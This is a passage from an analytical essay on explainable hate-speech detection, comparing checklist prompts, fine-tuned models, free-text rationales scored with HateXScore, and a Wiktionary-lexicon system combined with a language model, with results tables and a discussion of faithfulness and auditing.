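A tougher comparison is with the same language model trained directly on labelled messages. For Mistral 24B, the AUCs were:

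| Training collection | Checklist, same collection | Trained model, same collection | Checklist, other four | Trained model, other four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| HateXplain | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Mistral 24B is the checklist's best case for robustness. Across all eight models and three training collections, the checklist did better on unfamiliar messages in 8 of 24 comparisons and the trained model did better in 16. Girón and colleagues nonetheless describe the checklist as consistently more robust. They base this mainly on a relative score, which divides the AUC on another collection by the AUC on the training collection. A low AUC on the training collection therefore raises the score. With the smallest model, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist gave a better relative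 score (108 against 99 per cent) but a lower average AUC on the other collections (0.68 against 0.85).

Paschalides and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether splitting up the decision helps. They gave each model the same definition of hate speech whether they asked it for a verdict or for answers to two or three questions, which a fixed rule then combined. For most collections of messages, the rule counted a message as hateful only if it was abusive and targeted people for their identity.

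On three collections, the questions significantly improved F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and reduced it in 11. On HateCheck, they improved it in none of 10 comparisons and reduced it in 3. Neither commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, gained significantly on any collection. The largest improvement came from a small model that had labelled almost every comment hateful when asked directly.

Part of the reason is that misses accumulate when a rule requires more than one correct answer. Suppose a model correctly answers yes to each of two questions for 90 per cent of hateful messages, and its errors are independent. A rule that requires both answers then catches only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The same rule removes many false positives, because a harmless message is flagged only if the model gets both answers wrong. Under such a rule, one model's recall on HateCheck fell from 76 to 17 per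 cent. The questions instead made the commercial models flag more messages, including more harmless ones.

A checklist is worth using for its explanations, but an operator shouldn't expect it to make a current model more accurate. With a checklist, GPT-6 Sol's scores fell negligibly on three datasets and by almost 6 points on HateXplain.

### Reasons in free text

A language model can also explain in free text why a message is or isn't hateful. It might write that message A compares migrants to parasites, that message B warns against such comparisons, and that "what has to be done" in message C hints at violence. Free text suits implicit hate best because no slot or checklist limits what the explanation can cover.

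But the model's stated reason may not have influenced its verdict. If the model writes the verdict first, the reason comes too late to affect it. Even if the reason comes first, the verdict may not depend on it. A model might flag every post that mentions refugees and generate a plausible reason each time.

This is hard to test. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) recounts an objection that existing tests of faithfulness, at least for free-form explanations, measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. A model that flags every mention of refugees could be perfectly consistent. Comparing a model's reasons with human ones is also inconclusive, since people disagree about what makes a post toxic and can't always explain their judgments.

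Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, approached the problem by checking several things that a good explanation should contain. Their score is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Conclusion: 1 if the explanation clearly states whether the text is hateful.
- Quotation: how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes when a program masks the words that the explanation quotes. For a verdict of "not hateful", it is 1 minus the change. Quoting nothing or the whole text gives 0.
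- Group: 1 if the explanation names a protected group from a chosen list.
- Consistency: 1 for a verdict of "hateful" if the quotation part is at least 0.3 and the explanation names a group.

For a verdict of "hateful", the quotation part of the consistency check works much like comprehensiveness, except that it tests quoted words instead of highlighted ones. An explanation of message A that quoted only "crossing the border" would fail the check if masking those words barely changed the probability.

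Hu and Lee tested seven models on six collections in English, Chinese and Korean. The results for five of the models on HateCheck show how far accuracy and explanations can diverge:

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation | Consistency | Overall score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama 8B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
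| Gemma 2B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

Mistral 7B classified 85 per cent of the cases correctly, but only 24 per cent of its explanations passed the consistency check. The words it quoted apparently had little to do with its classifications. When the prompt included two worked examples, the share rose to 51 per cent, so the wording of a prompt can matter a lot. On HASOC, another English collection, GPT-4o had the best explanation score of the seven models but the lowest accuracy. These are all old models, and current ones probably do better on both measures.

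A high score doesn't mean the reason is right. One post says that calling somebody white trash is an insult to styrofoam and that the Ku Klux Klan is despicable. The explanation, which got a perfect score, was that the post is hateful because "white trash" is a slur against white people. The collection's label was "not hateful", which seems the better reading of a post against the Klan.

The consistency check can reject good explanations for harmless messages. According to the published formula, an explanation for a "not hateful" verdict can pass only if it names no protected group. A good explanation for message B has to mention refugees, so it would fail if refugees were on the list of protected groups.

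Hu and Lee suggest using the score to find doubtful labels. When a model's classification differed from the label, annotators agreed with the model in 75 per cent of cases if its explanation scored above 0.5, and in 23 per cent otherwise. However, the annotators read the explanation before deciding, so a well-written one may have persuaded them.

### A lexicon joined to a language model

In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis and colleagues describe a system meant to keep some of the advantages of a word list. They collected about 16,000 terms that the English, French and Greek editions of Wiktionary mark as derogatory, vulgar or similar. People filtered the Greek terms, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 filtered the English and French ones and wrote descriptions of the terms in all three languages. Two legal experts checked the whole Greek list and a tenth of the others, and were satisfied with more than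 90 per cent of the entries.

The term-based pipeline is one half of the system. In it, a language model uses the entry's description to judge each match in context and explains its decision in fewer than 100 words. If the meaning is very hard to determine, the model is supposed to assume it is harmless.

In the term-free pipeline, the model judges without the list whether a message attacks anyone for their identity. The system flags a message if either pipeline does. If both do, the model merges their explanations into one.

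The list would probably contribute nothing for messages A, B and C, because it leaves out insults that aren't tied to a particular group, such as "parasite". The term-free pipeline should flag message A and explain that it attacks migrants. It should clear message B, because the model is instructed to give quoted or reported hate little or no weight. Liartis and colleagues added that instruction after early versions flagged news headlines. The result for message C would depend on whether the model guessed whom "they" meant, since it doesn't see the conversation.

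To find out what each half contributes, Liartis and colleagues had 18 people from organisations concerned with online safety and digital rights label 1,600 tweets. The table shows F1 against the majority label. The smaller models are open ones based on Llama:

| Language | Model | Term-based only | Term-free only | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | Claude | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| English | Smaller model | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
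| French | Claude | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| French | Smaller model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Greek | Claude | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Greek | Smaller model | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The term-based pipeline was precise but found only about a third of the hateful tweets. Adding it to the term-free pipeline mainly increased recall. For Claude in English, recall rose from 76 to 89 per cent with almost no loss of precision.

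Some of that gain may not be due to the list. The instructions for the term-free pipeline told the model to ignore slurs that weren't aimed at anyone, but the definition of hate speech that Liartis and colleagues use includes them. They say that also asking this pipeline to look for derogatory terms helped only slightly, but they don't give figures.

The same 18 people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Average content ratings were 4.2 with Claude and 3.9 with the smaller model in English, about 4.4 with both in French, and 3.4 and 3.2 in Greek. The most common complaints were irrelevant information and excessive length, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. Explanations of wrong flags got lower marks for content but were still fluent. Nobody rated explanations from the term-free pipeline alone, so the ratings don't show whether the list improved the explanations.

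The ratings also measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The matched term and its description record part of the process, and a user can look them up and dispute them, but the judgement about what the writer meant comes from the language model. When both pipelines flag a message, the user reads a summary written after the decision.

### Is a reason useful if nobody can follow the network behind it?

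These designs can show what a highlight can't, such as that the author of message B opposes the words in it. But they also hide part of the computation from people. With a checklist, the author of message A can follow the tree but can't see how the ten answers were produced, so Rudin's objection to black boxes applies to each answer.

A good reply to this objection is that a moderator can check a reason without knowing how the network arrived at it. If the reason given is that message A compares migrants to parasites, the moderator can read the message and the rule and see whether the reason holds. If it does, removing the message is justified, even if the network reacted mainly to the word "border". If the message was about ticks, the reason is false, and its author can say so. We treat people the same way. Other judges can check a judge's written reasons, although nobody can trace how the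 judge's brain reached the verdict.

The reply works only if somebody can check the reason and does. Nobody can confirm from message C alone that "they" are asylum seekers. A fluent reason may also discourage checking, and GPT-3.5's wrong explanations seemed to mislead people in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Paschalides and colleagues accept that answers to individual questions can help people review posts, but they don't want anyone to treat those answers as verified reasons for sanctions or as a replacement for human review and appeal.

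Checking explanations one at a time also can't reveal unequal treatment. Suppose a network flags 90 per cent of the posts that dehumanise Christians and 50 per cent of those that dehumanise Muslims, and its explanation for each flag is correct. Every removal would be justified, yet Muslims would get much less protection. To discover this, an auditor would have to test the network on many pairs of posts that differ only in the group they target.

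For posts that the program clears, however, a checklist is more useful than a lexicon. If a user reports message C, a lexicon classifier can show only that no entry matched. A checklist shows ten answers, so a moderator can dispute a specific one, such as a "no" to the question about threats and wishes of harm.
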